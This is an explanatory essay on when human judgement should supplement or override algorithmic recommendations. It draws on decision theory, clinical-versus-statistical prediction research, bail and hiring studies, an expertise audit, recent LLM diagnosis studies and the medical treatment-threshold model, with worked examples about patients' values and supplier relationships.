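# Where Human Judgement Remains Necessary in Algorithmic Decisions: Patient Preferences and Soft Organisational Factors

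## What does a model's recommendation leave out?

Hospitals, courts, employers and purchasing departments now often consult a model before they decide. A model here is any statistical formula or AI system that turns data about a case into a prediction or recommendation, from a points score on paper to a large language model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) surveys such systems in criminal justice, health care, education and social services. In these settings, a judge, doctor or caseworker usually still makes the final decision. That person can follow the recommendation or override it by making a different choice in that case. Whether an override helps depends on what the recommendation left out and whether the person can supply it.

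In an invented example, surgeons have removed the same kind of tumour from two patients, whose follow-up scans look alike. For both, a model estimates a 20% chance that the cancer will return without further treatment and a 14% chance with a course of a certain drug. The drug leaves one patient in ten with lasting numbness in the fingers. The model recommends it to both. One patient is a retired accountant who wants whatever lowers the chance of a recurrence. The other is a concert pianist who will not risk the use of her hands.

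The other case concerns a factory that makes pumps and needs a year's supply of metal castings. A model scores the bids on price, defects and punctuality, and recommends a new bidder who is 6% cheaper than the present supplier. The buyer hesitates because twice in the past five years, when another firm failed to deliver, the present supplier ran its foundry through a weekend to keep the factory going, and charged nothing extra. Nobody entered either episode in the purchasing system. The buyer is weighing a soft factor, which is a consideration in an organisation's decision that is hard to score in advance, such as trust, willingness to adapt or the value of a partnership.

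### Predictions and decisions

The 20% and the 14% may both be exactly right. But a prediction gives only the likelihood of each outcome, and a decision also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be.

Suppose both patients count a recurrence as a loss of 100 points, so each has an expected loss of 20 without the drug. The accountant counts numb fingers as a loss of 10. With the drug, his expected loss is 14 points for the remaining risk of recurrence plus 1 for numbness (a tenth of 10), or 15 in all, so he should take it. The pianist counts numb fingers as a loss of 80. Her expected loss with the drug is 14 plus 8, or 22, so she is better off refusing it. The probabilities are the same for both patients, but the drug is the better choice only for someone who counts numb fingers as a loss of less than 60.

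Three economists at the University of Toronto, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, call the two ingredients prediction and judgement. In their notation a decision-maker picks an action $x$, the world turns out to be in some state $\theta$, and the payoff is $u(x,\theta)$. A prediction is a signal $s$ that sharpens the probabilities of the states. The decision-maker then solves

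$$\max_{x} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s),$$

where $F(\theta \mid s)$ is the distribution of states given the signal. Textbook decision theory takes $u$ as known. Agrawal and his co-authors drop that assumption, and judgement is their name for the costly process of working out $u$. A bank that screens card payments for fraud needs more than the probability that a payment is fraudulent. It also has to know what it loses by refusing an honest customer and what it loses by letting a thief through.

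Their model has two possible states, a safe action that always pays $S$, and a risky action that pays either a high amount $R$ or a low amount $r$. The decision-maker does not know which state brings which payoff. Suppose $R = 10$, $S = 6$ and $r = 0$, with even odds that the risky action pays off in any given state. With neither prediction nor judgement, the best choice is the safe action, which pays 6. Adding a machine that identifies the state perfectly does not raise this figure, because someone who cannot tell which state favours the risky action gains nothing from learning the state. Judgement alone, if it costs nothing, raises the expected payoff to 7, and the two together raise it to 8. This case is extreme, since a doctor always knows that a malignant mass is worse than a benign one, and real predictions are therefore never worthless in this way. But it shows why the value of a prediction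 depends on someone having worked out the payoffs. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) keep the same division in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, where they describe prediction as assigning probabilities to outcomes and judgement as assigning values to their consequences.

A system that recommends an action, rather than only estimating probabilities, must therefore rely on values. These are often expressed in a decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. Liu and colleagues point out that a threshold can come from an organisation's budget, or from a view about how bad false alarms are compared with missed cases. Neither has to take the affected person into account. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) object to diagnostic systems with built-in thresholds because patients differ in how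 they regard false positives and false negatives.

Values also enter through the choice of what to predict. Many American health systems pick patients for extra care by forecasting their future medical costs, a practice that Liu and colleagues trace to the records hospitals keep for billing. An accurate forecast may still rank people by something other than need. *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* (2023) argues in general that AI engineers focus on accuracy and assess outcomes too roughly. The paper doesn't measure how often this neglect does harm, but the cost-forecasting programmes are a fair example of the problem.

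### Four gaps, four remedies

Even the economists who made "judgement" a technical term use it loosely. Their earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), treats it as the ability to notice a hidden opportunity or cost that nobody could describe to the machine in advance. That definition fits the foundry's weekend work fairly well but fits the pianist badly, because nothing about her case is hidden from anyone who asks her. A recommendation may lack four different things, which are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

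Some of what a recommendation leaves out is unrecorded information, meaning facts relevant to the outcome that the person deciding can observe but the model is not given. The two weekends at the foundry are such facts. So is the tingling in the feet that the accountant mentions as he leaves the consulting room, if it raises his own chance of numbness above one in ten. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge or caseworker who reacts to someone's demeanour. They add that if past decisions depended on demeanour and the records omit it, analysts who compare people who received help with those who did not may credit the help with a difference that already existed. The remedy is to record such facts in a form that a model can use.

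The recommendation to the pianist leaves out her values, and the remedy is to ask her about them. More data about her tumour might turn the 20% into 19%, but it would not answer her objection. Two physicians, James Weinstein and Ogan Gurel, describe a similar real case in a July 2026 opinion piece for the L.A. Times. An AI symptom checker had flagged a heart rhythm abnormality in a retired teacher and favoured an invasive procedure. A conversation revealed that the teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring, which also had good evidence behind them, suited those aims better. This is a single anecdote, and one of the physicians works for Microsoft, which sells AI systems, but here too the recommendation left out what the patient wanted.

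In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making in Health Care*, Bundorf and Polyakova (2024) apply the economists' division to medicine, calling its two parts "prediction" and "preferences". Asking patients what they prefer is difficult because, as they note, patients may have no well-formed preferences about treatment outcomes until somebody helps them form some. They also explain why two shortcuts fail. A system could recommend whatever satisfied earlier patients with similar characteristics, but that assumes those patients chose well, and if they had, nobody like them would need advice. Or it could apply an expert's weighting to everyone, but that ignores the differences between patients that the system was supposed to respect.

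Records and questions leave part of the buyer's problem unsolved. Suppose the factory logs the two weekends, and the model now gives the present supplier credit for them. The model is then treating helpfulness as a fixed property of the firm, like the size of its furnace. But the supplier may have helped because it expected next year's order, and the buyer's decision will change that expectation. Economists use the term "relational contract" for an unwritten understanding that both sides keep for the sake of future dealings. The model leaves out the decision's effect on the supplier's later conduct. The remedy is to estimate separately what the supplier will do if it wins the order and what it will do if it loses.

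The records make that difficult because they contain only the outcome of the choice the buyer made. The methods Liu and colleagues describe for estimating the outcome of the other choice usually assume that a decision about one party does not affect anyone else's outcomes, which seems doubtful when rival suppliers are watching how the factory treats its old partner. They also cite Koepke and Robinson's 2018 argument that criminal justice predictions can overestimate risk if they ignore recent reforms, such as changes to bail. Patients change their behaviour too. If a doctor talks someone into a drug they did not want, the patient may stop taking it, and the 14% may no longer apply.

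Finally, a recommendation leaves out who is responsible for the decision. *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, quotes a 57-year-old man on what happens when a system warns against a drug and the patient gets it anyway: "well, then it's a human error". He assumes there is a doctor to blame. More data about the patient or the supplier can't determine who is responsible. An institution has to assign that responsibility, and a signature may not be enough. In a 2018 model by Agrawal and colleagues, someone in charge of many decisions does best by concentrating on those where judgement matters most and letting the machine's output settle the rest, including some that their own attention would have improved. The paper describes this as the machine holding real authority while the human keeps formal authority. The result is theoretical, but it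 will seem plausible to anyone who has approved a long queue of routine requests.

Organisations can easily choose the wrong remedy. A hospital might respond to the pianist's case by retraining its model on more tumours, or a factory might respond to its missing records by requiring a manager's signature on every order. The phrase "soft factor" makes such mistakes more likely because even a single soft factor can mean different things. Trust in a supplier, for example, may stand for an unlogged fact, a guess about future conduct, or the buyer's liking for the people at the foundry.

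### Lifestyle as a fact and as a preference

A missing fact is hardest to distinguish from a missing value when doctors talk about lifestyle. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) illustrates judgement with a doctor who suggests a treatment based on the patient's "age, lifestyle, and family status" and then offers to discuss how the patient feels about the risks and side effects. An anonymous reader commented under the article that age and lifestyle are simply more data for a prediction. This objection seems to hold for the patient's circumstances, but not for how the patient feels about the risks and side effects.

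Suppose a third patient has the same scan but works nights, and the drug comes as tablets that patients must take every twelve hours with a meal. His shifts change from week to week, so he will miss many doses, and the drug might cut his risk of recurrence only from 20% to 18%. Because his working hours affect his outcome, they belong in the prediction, and a model with a field for shift work could use them. If he minds numb fingers as much as the accountant does, his expected loss is 19 points with the drug and 20 without it, so the treatment is barely worth having.

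The pianist's profession changes how much numb fingers would matter to her, so it affects the payoffs but not any of the probabilities. The test is whether a detail changes how often an outcome occurs or only how good or bad the outcome is for this person.

The test sorts details by their role in a given decision, and a single detail can have both roles. When the night worker says that he "cannot" keep to the schedule, he may mean that day shifts pay less and he would rather not move. Whether the treatment is worth the lost pay then depends on his values, and a doctor who treats this only as an adherence problem has made the decision for him. The reverse mistake is to infer a preference from a fact. A different pianist, a month from retirement, might want the drug. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a narrative review, advises that AI systems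 should not infer values from demographic data or hide value judgements in how they rank options.

*Unlikely Storyteller*, a comparison of medical replies by clinicians and by AI, distinguishes tailoring advice to a patient's constraints from incorporating the patient's preferences, because an adviser can tailor the advice and still make the whole decision. Clinicians incorporated preferences in 15.0% of replies. The AI did so in 20.6% without special instructions and in 54.2% with a prompt that asked for a narrative style. Advice that fits a patient's circumstances may therefore not reflect what the patient wants, whether it comes from a clinician or an AI.

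### Missing now, or missing for good?

The gaps described so far are in models as they were built, and a sceptic can fairly reply that these gaps are temporary. The factory could log its emergencies. The hospital could ask the pianist a few questions and enter her answers as weights. With enough records of orders won and lost, a model could forecast how suppliers react to losing one. A software vendor could accept legal liability. On this view, "not captured" describes only the current records and doesn't show what a machine could do with better ones.

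Agrawal and colleagues make much of this case themselves. They defined judgement as an intervention that nobody can describe, and they concede that this definition only works at a single moment. Each time a person steps in because of a hidden drawback, the intervention becomes a data point, and with enough data points the machine may infer when such drawbacks arise. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly argues that once people state their values explicitly, developers can build algorithms that use them. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) extends the economic argument from cheap prediction to cheap evaluation.

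The sceptic is already partly right about values, because patients can now type theirs into a language model. The 2019 model rested on the claim that an AI had no way to impute a human's utility function, but a present-day language model does not have to impute one. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four families of language models on descriptions of clinical cases, and all four changed their recommendations when the patient's stated values changed. Weinstein and Gurel's assertion that AI cannot address what matters most to a patient therefore looks too strong. The symptom checker in their story lacked the teacher's answer, which is different from being unable to use it. However, the models in the experiment acknowledged the patient's values every time, even when their advice barely changed, and instructing them to list those values before reasoning made the advice less responsive.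 These results are exploratory, since the experiment used only two case descriptions in one phase and one in the other.

Agrawal and colleagues also name three obstacles that better engineering may not remove. The first is that rare events provide too little data to learn from. Two emergencies in five years, for example, are too few to judge any supplier's goodwill. The second is privacy, because people may refuse to disclose some facts. The third is that a machine that learns from human interventions needs someone willing to train it, and a buyer who suspects that the logbook is there to replace her has good reason to keep it badly. These obstacles vary in degree, and a large retailer with thousands of suppliers might overcome the first one where a pump factory cannot.

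Answerability differs from the other three gaps because it is not a fact that a model could learn. This alone does not require a person to be in charge of each decision, since a legislature could make the hospital or the vendor liable and let the model make the individual decisions.

The sceptic's best point may be that human judgement is itself unreliable. The economists assume in their model that judgement is accurate, but they acknowledge that real human judgement has biases, so using less of it could improve many decisions. The buyer remembers two weekends of exceptional effort at the foundry, but she may have forgotten a string of late deliveries, and the new bidder might have done as much for its own customers. The model's omissions give her a reason to look further, but they are not evidence that what she adds is correct.

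## When does an expert know something that the model does not?

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and the results have mostly been bad for the experts. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published a book comparing two ways of predicting what a patient will do. In clinical prediction, a professional reads the patient's file and makes a forecast by judgement, while in statistical prediction, someone puts the facts in the file through a formula and accepts the result. Meehl argued that the formula makes better use of the same facts. Many clinicians rejected this, but he defended it throughout his career, at times with the psychologist Robyn Dawes.

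*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) drew on 136 studies and reported that formulas were almost always at least as accurate as experts across a wide range of outcomes. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the numerical results of studies on health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others, the two were about equally accurate, and experts were rarely clearly better. When accuracy is equal, the formula is still preferable in practice because it costs almost nothing to run.

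### Why simple formulas do well

Unlike a person, a formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites Eren and Mocan, who found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Whatever these judges knew about the children, the football result added error to their sentencing.

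A formula also keeps its weights fixed. Once past outcomes have shown how much a previous missed court date matters, the formula gives it that weight in every case. An expert tends to give more weight to whatever is most vivid. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes how this happens in American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in which judges were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They often released dangerous defendants with a minor charge, and treated low-risk defendants with a serious charge as though they were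 dangerous.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better at preventing crime than the judges. Such a model keeps the judges' general policy but drops their day-to-day departures from it. If those departures had mostly reflected real knowledge about individuals, the model should have done worse than the judges.

Experts may also use less of the information in a file than they think. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. This weakens a common defence of human judgement, that experts weigh many subtle considerations at once.

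These results have two limits. The first is that the older contests mainly tested how well people combine information. Grove and Meehl start from a given set of data about a person and compare two ways of turning it into a forecast. People seem to be fairly good at collecting information and worse at combining it, and Meehl was happy to use a clinician's impressions in a formula once somebody had coded them as numbers. So the expert's poor record at combining facts doesn't show whether the expert knows relevant facts that are missing from the data.

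A formula also has to fit the people it is applied to. Liu and colleagues cite an outside check of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that many American hospitals had installed. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. We should not expect the average result from 136 studies to hold for a model that performs this poorly.

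### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. The doctor should ignore the formula. A "broken-leg case" has come to mean one in which a rare, decisive fact outside the model's data justifies an override.

The example works because nobody disputes the fracture and it is almost certain to keep the man at home. Meehl thought that mental health professionals hardly ever had a fact this good. Most of the cases from the previous section also fall short. The foundry's two weekends of extra work are beyond dispute, but what they imply about next year's deliveries is a guess. The tingling in the accountant's feet raises his chance of lasting numbness without making it certain. News that the cheaper bidder had filed for bankruptcy that morning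 would give the buyer a fact as good as the broken leg.

A hypothetical example shows how often a clinician's overrides must be justified. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80% of them right. Ten of the cases contain a real broken leg, which makes the formula's prediction wrong. A clinician spots all ten, but also thinks she sees a broken leg in 90 ordinary cases, and reverses the formula in all 100. She corrects ten errors in the real cases. In the 90 ordinary cases, the formula was right about 72 times and wrong about 18 times, so reversing it adds 72 errors and corrects 18. She ends up with 44 more errors than the formula alone. To break even, three in eight of her overrides would have to involve a real broken leg.

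People are likely to see too many exceptions to a model's advice. Every case has details that the model lacks, so anyone who looks for a reason to make an exception will find one. People also look harder for facts that support what they already think, and may remember their successes better than their failures. Feedback does little to correct this. A judge who jails a defendant against the model's advice never finds out whether the defendant would have come to court, so the judge can't learn that the decision was a mistake.

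### What happens when people overrule a score

That missing feedback is also a problem for researchers, who see the later conduct only of defendants whom judges released and applicants whom managers hired. The others may have differed in ways the records do not show. Another problem is that a decision may serve aims other than the one they measure.

The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li compared managers, rather than individual decisions, at 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was waiting. If managers made these exceptions because of sound knowledge that the test lacked, those who made more of them should have ended up with better staff. Instead, among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more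 exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. Managers want more from a worker than a long stay, so some exceptions may have had benefits that this measure missed. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers mostly overrule the test because they know better.

When a court assigns cases at random, its judges see a similar mix of defendants, but some are stricter than others. Researchers can therefore use the lenient judges' releases to estimate what would have happened to people whom the strict judges jailed. Using this method in simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could cut crime (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Rambachan (2024), using the same data and weaker assumptions about what judges want, estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.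 Replacing judges with an algorithm where they made such mistakes improved on human decisions, but the results of replacing them everywhere depended on how one weighs crime against jailing.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied overrides directly. They again used random assignment and trained models to predict the decisions of 62 judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a minority of the judges did better than the algorithm. To find out what information these judges were using, the researchers went back to the case reports and coded facts that the algorithm had not received, including aggravating circumstances, homelessness, an out-of-state address and a pretrial officer's recommendation.

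Adding these facts made a model better at predicting the decisions of the successful judges and worse at predicting those of the unsuccessful ones. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Both groups had information that the algorithm did not have, but they acted on different parts of it.

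The explanation of why some judges succeed is tentative because it rests on only 62 judges. But it suggests that part of what the good judges knew was information in the case reports that had not been recorded as data. Once the researchers had turned it into data, a model could use it too. To keep the benefit of these judges' knowledge, a court could start by adding the same fields to its score.

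Overrides can also introduce bias, which is worse than noise. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges in Virginia who received a score meant to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the score. They departed towards longer sentences for Black defendants, though a judge might describe each decision as attention to the individual.

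Some evidence from courts favours judges over the formula. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) examined the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor points score that many American courts use before trial. They found that its recommendations misclassified defendants more often than judges deciding alone did, and called for cash bail too often. Kleinberg and colleagues had compared judges with a sophisticated algorithm built for their study, of a kind that few courts have. Whether an override is likely to help depends as much on the score as on the judge.

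### An audit for expertise

An expert can hold a valuable fact and still forecast badly, so counting errors won't reveal whether the fact is there. Alur and colleagues, a group of computer scientists at MIT and physicians at Yale, show this with a small mathematical example. An outcome $Y$ depends on something in the data, $X$, on something that only the expert can see, $U$, and on luck:

$$Y = X + U + \epsilon_1.$$

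The best an algorithm can do with the data is to predict $X$. The expert sees both quantities but handles them crudely, registering only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise of her own:

$$\hat{Y} = \operatorname{sign}(X) + \operatorname{sign}(U) + \epsilon_2.$$

Suppose $X$ is 10 in two cases, $U$ is $+1$ in the first and $-1$ in the second, and there is no noise. The outcomes are then 11 and 9. The algorithm predicts 10 for both and is off by 1 each time. The expert predicts 2 and 0 and is off by 9 each time, but she ranks the two cases correctly, which no algorithm that uses only $X$ can do.

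The audit that Alur and colleagues propose tests whether an expert can tell apart cases that are identical in the data. It needs only past cases, with the expert's forecast and the outcome for each.

1. Pair up cases that look the same, or as nearly the same as possible, in the data that the model receives.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two forecasts and leave the outcomes where they are.
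3. Work out the total error of the forecasts after the swaps, for example by adding up the squared differences between forecast and outcome.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and count how often the shuffled forecasts do better than the real ones.

If the expert has nothing useful beyond the data, it shouldn't matter which of two matching cases gets which forecast. In statistical notation, the hypothesis under test is

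$$H_0: Y \perp\!\!\!\perp \hat{Y} \mid X,$$

which means that once the data $X$ are known, the expert's forecast carries no further information about the outcome. Write $D_0$ for the real data, $D_1, \dots, D_K$ for the shuffled versions and $F$ for the total error. The result of the audit is the share of shuffles with a smaller error than the real data, where a coin toss decides any ties:

$$\tau_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[F(D_k) \lesssim F(D_0)\right].$$

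A very small share means that the expert's forecasts fit the outcomes better than luck would explain.

Suppose two patients arrive in an emergency department with the same age, pulse and blood count. The doctor admits one and sends the other home, and only the one she admitted turns out to need hospital care. Swapping the decisions would turn two correct calls into two errors. An auditor learns nothing from pairs in which both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome, because a swap would leave the total error unchanged. If 20 pairs remain and the doctors made the correct decisions in 15 of them, luck is a poor explanation, since coin tosses would do at least that well only about 2% of the time.

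Real patients rarely match exactly, and a mismatch can produce a false alarm. If one patient in a pair is slightly older, the doctor may have admitted him for his age, which the model can see as well. Alur and colleagues prove a limit on this risk. When the auditor rejects $H_0$ at level $\alpha$, the chance of doing so wrongly is at most

$$\alpha + \left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^L\right) + \frac{1}{K+1},$$

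where $L$ is the number of pairs and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the worst-matched pair is from a fair coin toss. The middle term grows quickly. With 100 pairs and an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.001, it already adds more than nine percentage points. More pairs make the audit better at detecting real knowledge, but the later pairs are usually worse matches, and the guarantee weakens as they come in.

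The group applied the audit to patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding in the emergency department of a large academic hospital system. Doctors there decide whether to admit these patients or send them home, and can use a common risk score with nine inputs as guidance. The score was very good at identifying the patients who needed care, and arguably more accurate than the doctors. The audit still gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information about who needed a bed that was missing from the score. Like the expert in the example, the doctors seem to make decisions that are quite noisy but contain a real signal. Alur and colleagues conclude that greater accuracy alone does not justify automating a decision.

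A positive result doesn't identify which doctors noticed something missing from the data, or what they noticed, which could be a patient's pallor or a remark from a relative. A group of ten may pass the audit because of one gifted doctor. Passing also doesn't show that doctors should be free to override the score, since their overrides might still do more harm than good. Alur and colleagues treat the audit as a check on whether a combination of doctor and score could beat the score alone, and building such a combination is a separate task. The result also depends on what the data currently include. If nurses started to record pallor, the same doctors might fail the next audit without having got any worse. A failed audit may also just mean that there were too few close pairs to detect anything.

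The mathematics also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. This assumption fails completely for the pump factory and its old supplier. It is doubtful even in a hospital, because patients on a ward receive tests and treatments that patients at home do not. If those treatments were later used to judge who "needed" admission, admitting a patient would itself make the admission look more necessary.

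The audit cannot assess judgements about values, because it tests decisions only against an outcome that somebody has chosen to measure. Suppose two patients have the same bleeding risk, and one asks to go home because her husband has dementia and is alone in the house. The doctor agrees. Her husband's condition does not affect whether she bleeds again, so the doctor's decision counts as noise in the audit, although it may well have been right. A department could therefore fail the audit even if it listened carefully to such wishes, or pass without ever asking about them.

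### Diagnosis in 2026

The formulas in Meehl's book could use only information that somebody had coded. Language models can read the notes, and in diagnosis they now perform against physicians roughly as simple formulas did against psychologists. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared doctors with OpenAI's o1 series, language models from late 2024, in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April 2026. They first tested a preview version of o1 on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. It might have seen some of these published cases in training, but its accuracy was not significantly lower on cases from after its training cut-off.

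The model's advantage over physicians varied more in other experiments. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians with ordinary reference sources. On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, it scored 97% against 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. It was also not significantly better than physicians at listing diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss.

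The part of the study that drew the most attention used 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. When asked to guess the source of each list, both scorers mostly answered that they couldn't tell. One named the source correctly for 15.2% of the lists and the other for 3.1%.

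| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the model led the better physician by nine patients out of 76 at triage and by two at admission. The differences were significant only at the first two points of comparison.

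The information each side had matters more here than the size of the gap. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes it in detail. The model and the physicians received the same text from the patient's electronic record. At triage this meant age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, how the patient had arrived, and the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. Later it included the history, physical examination findings, laboratory results, written reports on scans, and the treating doctors' reasoning. The two physicians worked from these records alone. They were also specialists in internal medicine, so the headline of KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) is a little misleading.

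This makes the study a modern version of Meehl's contest, which tests who can better combine the information in the same file. It gives good evidence that a language model can now do this better than physicians, even when the file is a messy hospital record. It gives almost no evidence about unrecorded information, because the physicians were not given any. Brodeur and colleagues stress that their comparison covers only text, while a doctor at the bedside also notices things such as how distressed a patient sounds. Much of the text that the model read also existed only because a nurse or doctor had looked at the patient and decided what to write down.

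Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* to a press release that spoke of emergency room decisions, because the model's task was to give second opinions on diagnoses, not to manage patients in real time. Adam Rodman, one of the study's authors, conceded to KIOS that the model would probably have done worse with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital. M3 Global Research, a market research firm, reports that another 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, found that language models tend to settle on one diagnosis too early when several remain possible.

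The reported gap between models and physicians has grown since o1. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reported that a Microsoft system, which simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The study has passed peer review, according to *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026), but it took place in a controlled simulation, so it is evidence about solving cases that somebody has already written up. Choosing a treatment once the diagnosis is known also depends on what the patient wants.

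A hospital could test whether its doctors still have useful information that a language model lacks. Alur and colleagues note that the data $X$ in their audit can be a model's prediction. The hospital could therefore pair patients to whom the model had given the same probability of, say, a blood clot in the lung, swap the treating doctors' judgements within each pair, and see whether accuracy fell. The timing would need care, because once a doctor has typed her suspicion into the notes, the model can use it and her knowledge will look like the model's own. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that software which listens to consultations could serve as a basis for research on sounds, images and other signals missing from written records. If the hospital also gave those signals to its model, its doctors would have less information that the model lacked.

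## How do a patient's preferences change the right medical decision?

Doctors often have to decide on treatment before they know whether a patient has the disease. Waiting may harm a patient who has it, while treating everyone exposes healthy people to side effects. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment becomes the better choice. This threshold can differ between two people with the same test results, because it depends on how each of them values the outcomes. A choice is called preference-sensitive when, as here, more than one option is reasonable and the best one depends on the values of the person affected.

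### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having an eye disease. (The disease and the figures are invented.) Without treatment, 40% of people with the disease lose the sight of one eye. A drug cuts that to 20%, but it also makes 2% of the people who take it deaf in one ear, whether or not they have the disease. No further test is available, so the patient has to decide now whether to take it.

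Among 100 such patients, 20 have the disease, and 8 of those would lose the sight in one eye without treatment. If all 100 take the drug, 4 lose the sight in one eye and 2 lose the hearing in one ear. The drug therefore prevents four cases of sight loss and causes two of hearing loss. A patient who minds the two losses equally should take it, but a court interpreter who would mind losing hearing three times as much should not, because to her two cases of hearing loss are as bad as six of sight loss, and the drug prevents only four.

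Pauker and Kassirer's method does this sum for any disease. It uses a number, called a utility, for how good each of four results would be: $U_1$ for a patient who has the disease and gets the treatment, $U_2$ for one who gets the treatment without having the disease, $U_3$ for one who has the disease and goes untreated, and $U_4$ for one who has neither. If $p$ is the probability of disease, the expected utilities of the two choices are

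$$EU(\text{treat}) = pU_1 + (1-p)U_2, \qquad EU(\text{do not treat}) = pU_3 + (1-p)U_4.$$

The net benefit of treating someone who has the disease is $B = U_1 - U_3$. The net harm of treating someone who does not have it is $H = U_4 - U_2$. Treatment is better when $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)H$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

The fraction on the right is the treatment threshold. It rises as the treatment becomes more harmful and falls as it becomes more useful.

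In the eye disease example, the loss of an eye counts as 50 points. The patient who minds both losses equally also counts the loss of his hearing as 50 points. If he takes the drug without having the disease, he has a 2% chance of losing his hearing, so $H = 1$. If he has the disease, the drug lowers his chance of losing an eye by 20 percentage points, which is worth 10 points. Subtracting the same 1 point for the risk to his hearing gives $B = 9$. The interpreter counts the loss of hearing as 150 points, so $H = 3$ and $B = 7$.

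| | Minds both losses equally | Court interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Net harm without the disease, $H$ | 1 | 3 |
| Net benefit with the disease, $B$ | 9 | 7 |
| Treatment threshold | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Expected gain from treatment at $p = 0.20$ | +1 point | −1 point |

Suppose a hospital's software recommends the drug whenever the probability of disease is above a built-in cutoff of 0.15. Both patients are at 0.20, so the software recommends the drug to both, which is wrong for the interpreter. A cutoff of $t$ is right only for a patient whose ratio of harm to benefit, $H/B$, equals $t/(1-t)$. For a cutoff of 0.15, that is a patient for whom the benefit of treatment if they have the disease is nearly six times the harm if they don't.

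The original model did not say where a patient's values should go. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, gave them a separate term:

$$P_t = \frac{RV_H \cdot H_{rx}}{RRR \cdot M}.$$

Here $P_t$ is the threshold, $H_{rx}$ is how often the treatment does harm, $M$ is how often the untreated disease does harm, and $RRR$ is the share of that harm which the treatment prevents. $RV_H$ is how bad the patient considers the treatment's harm compared with the disease's. For the eye drug, the threshold is 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.10 for a patient who considers the two harms equally bad, and 0.30 for the interpreter. Clinical trials can supply $H_{rx}$, $M$ and $RRR$, but only the patient can supply $RV_H$.

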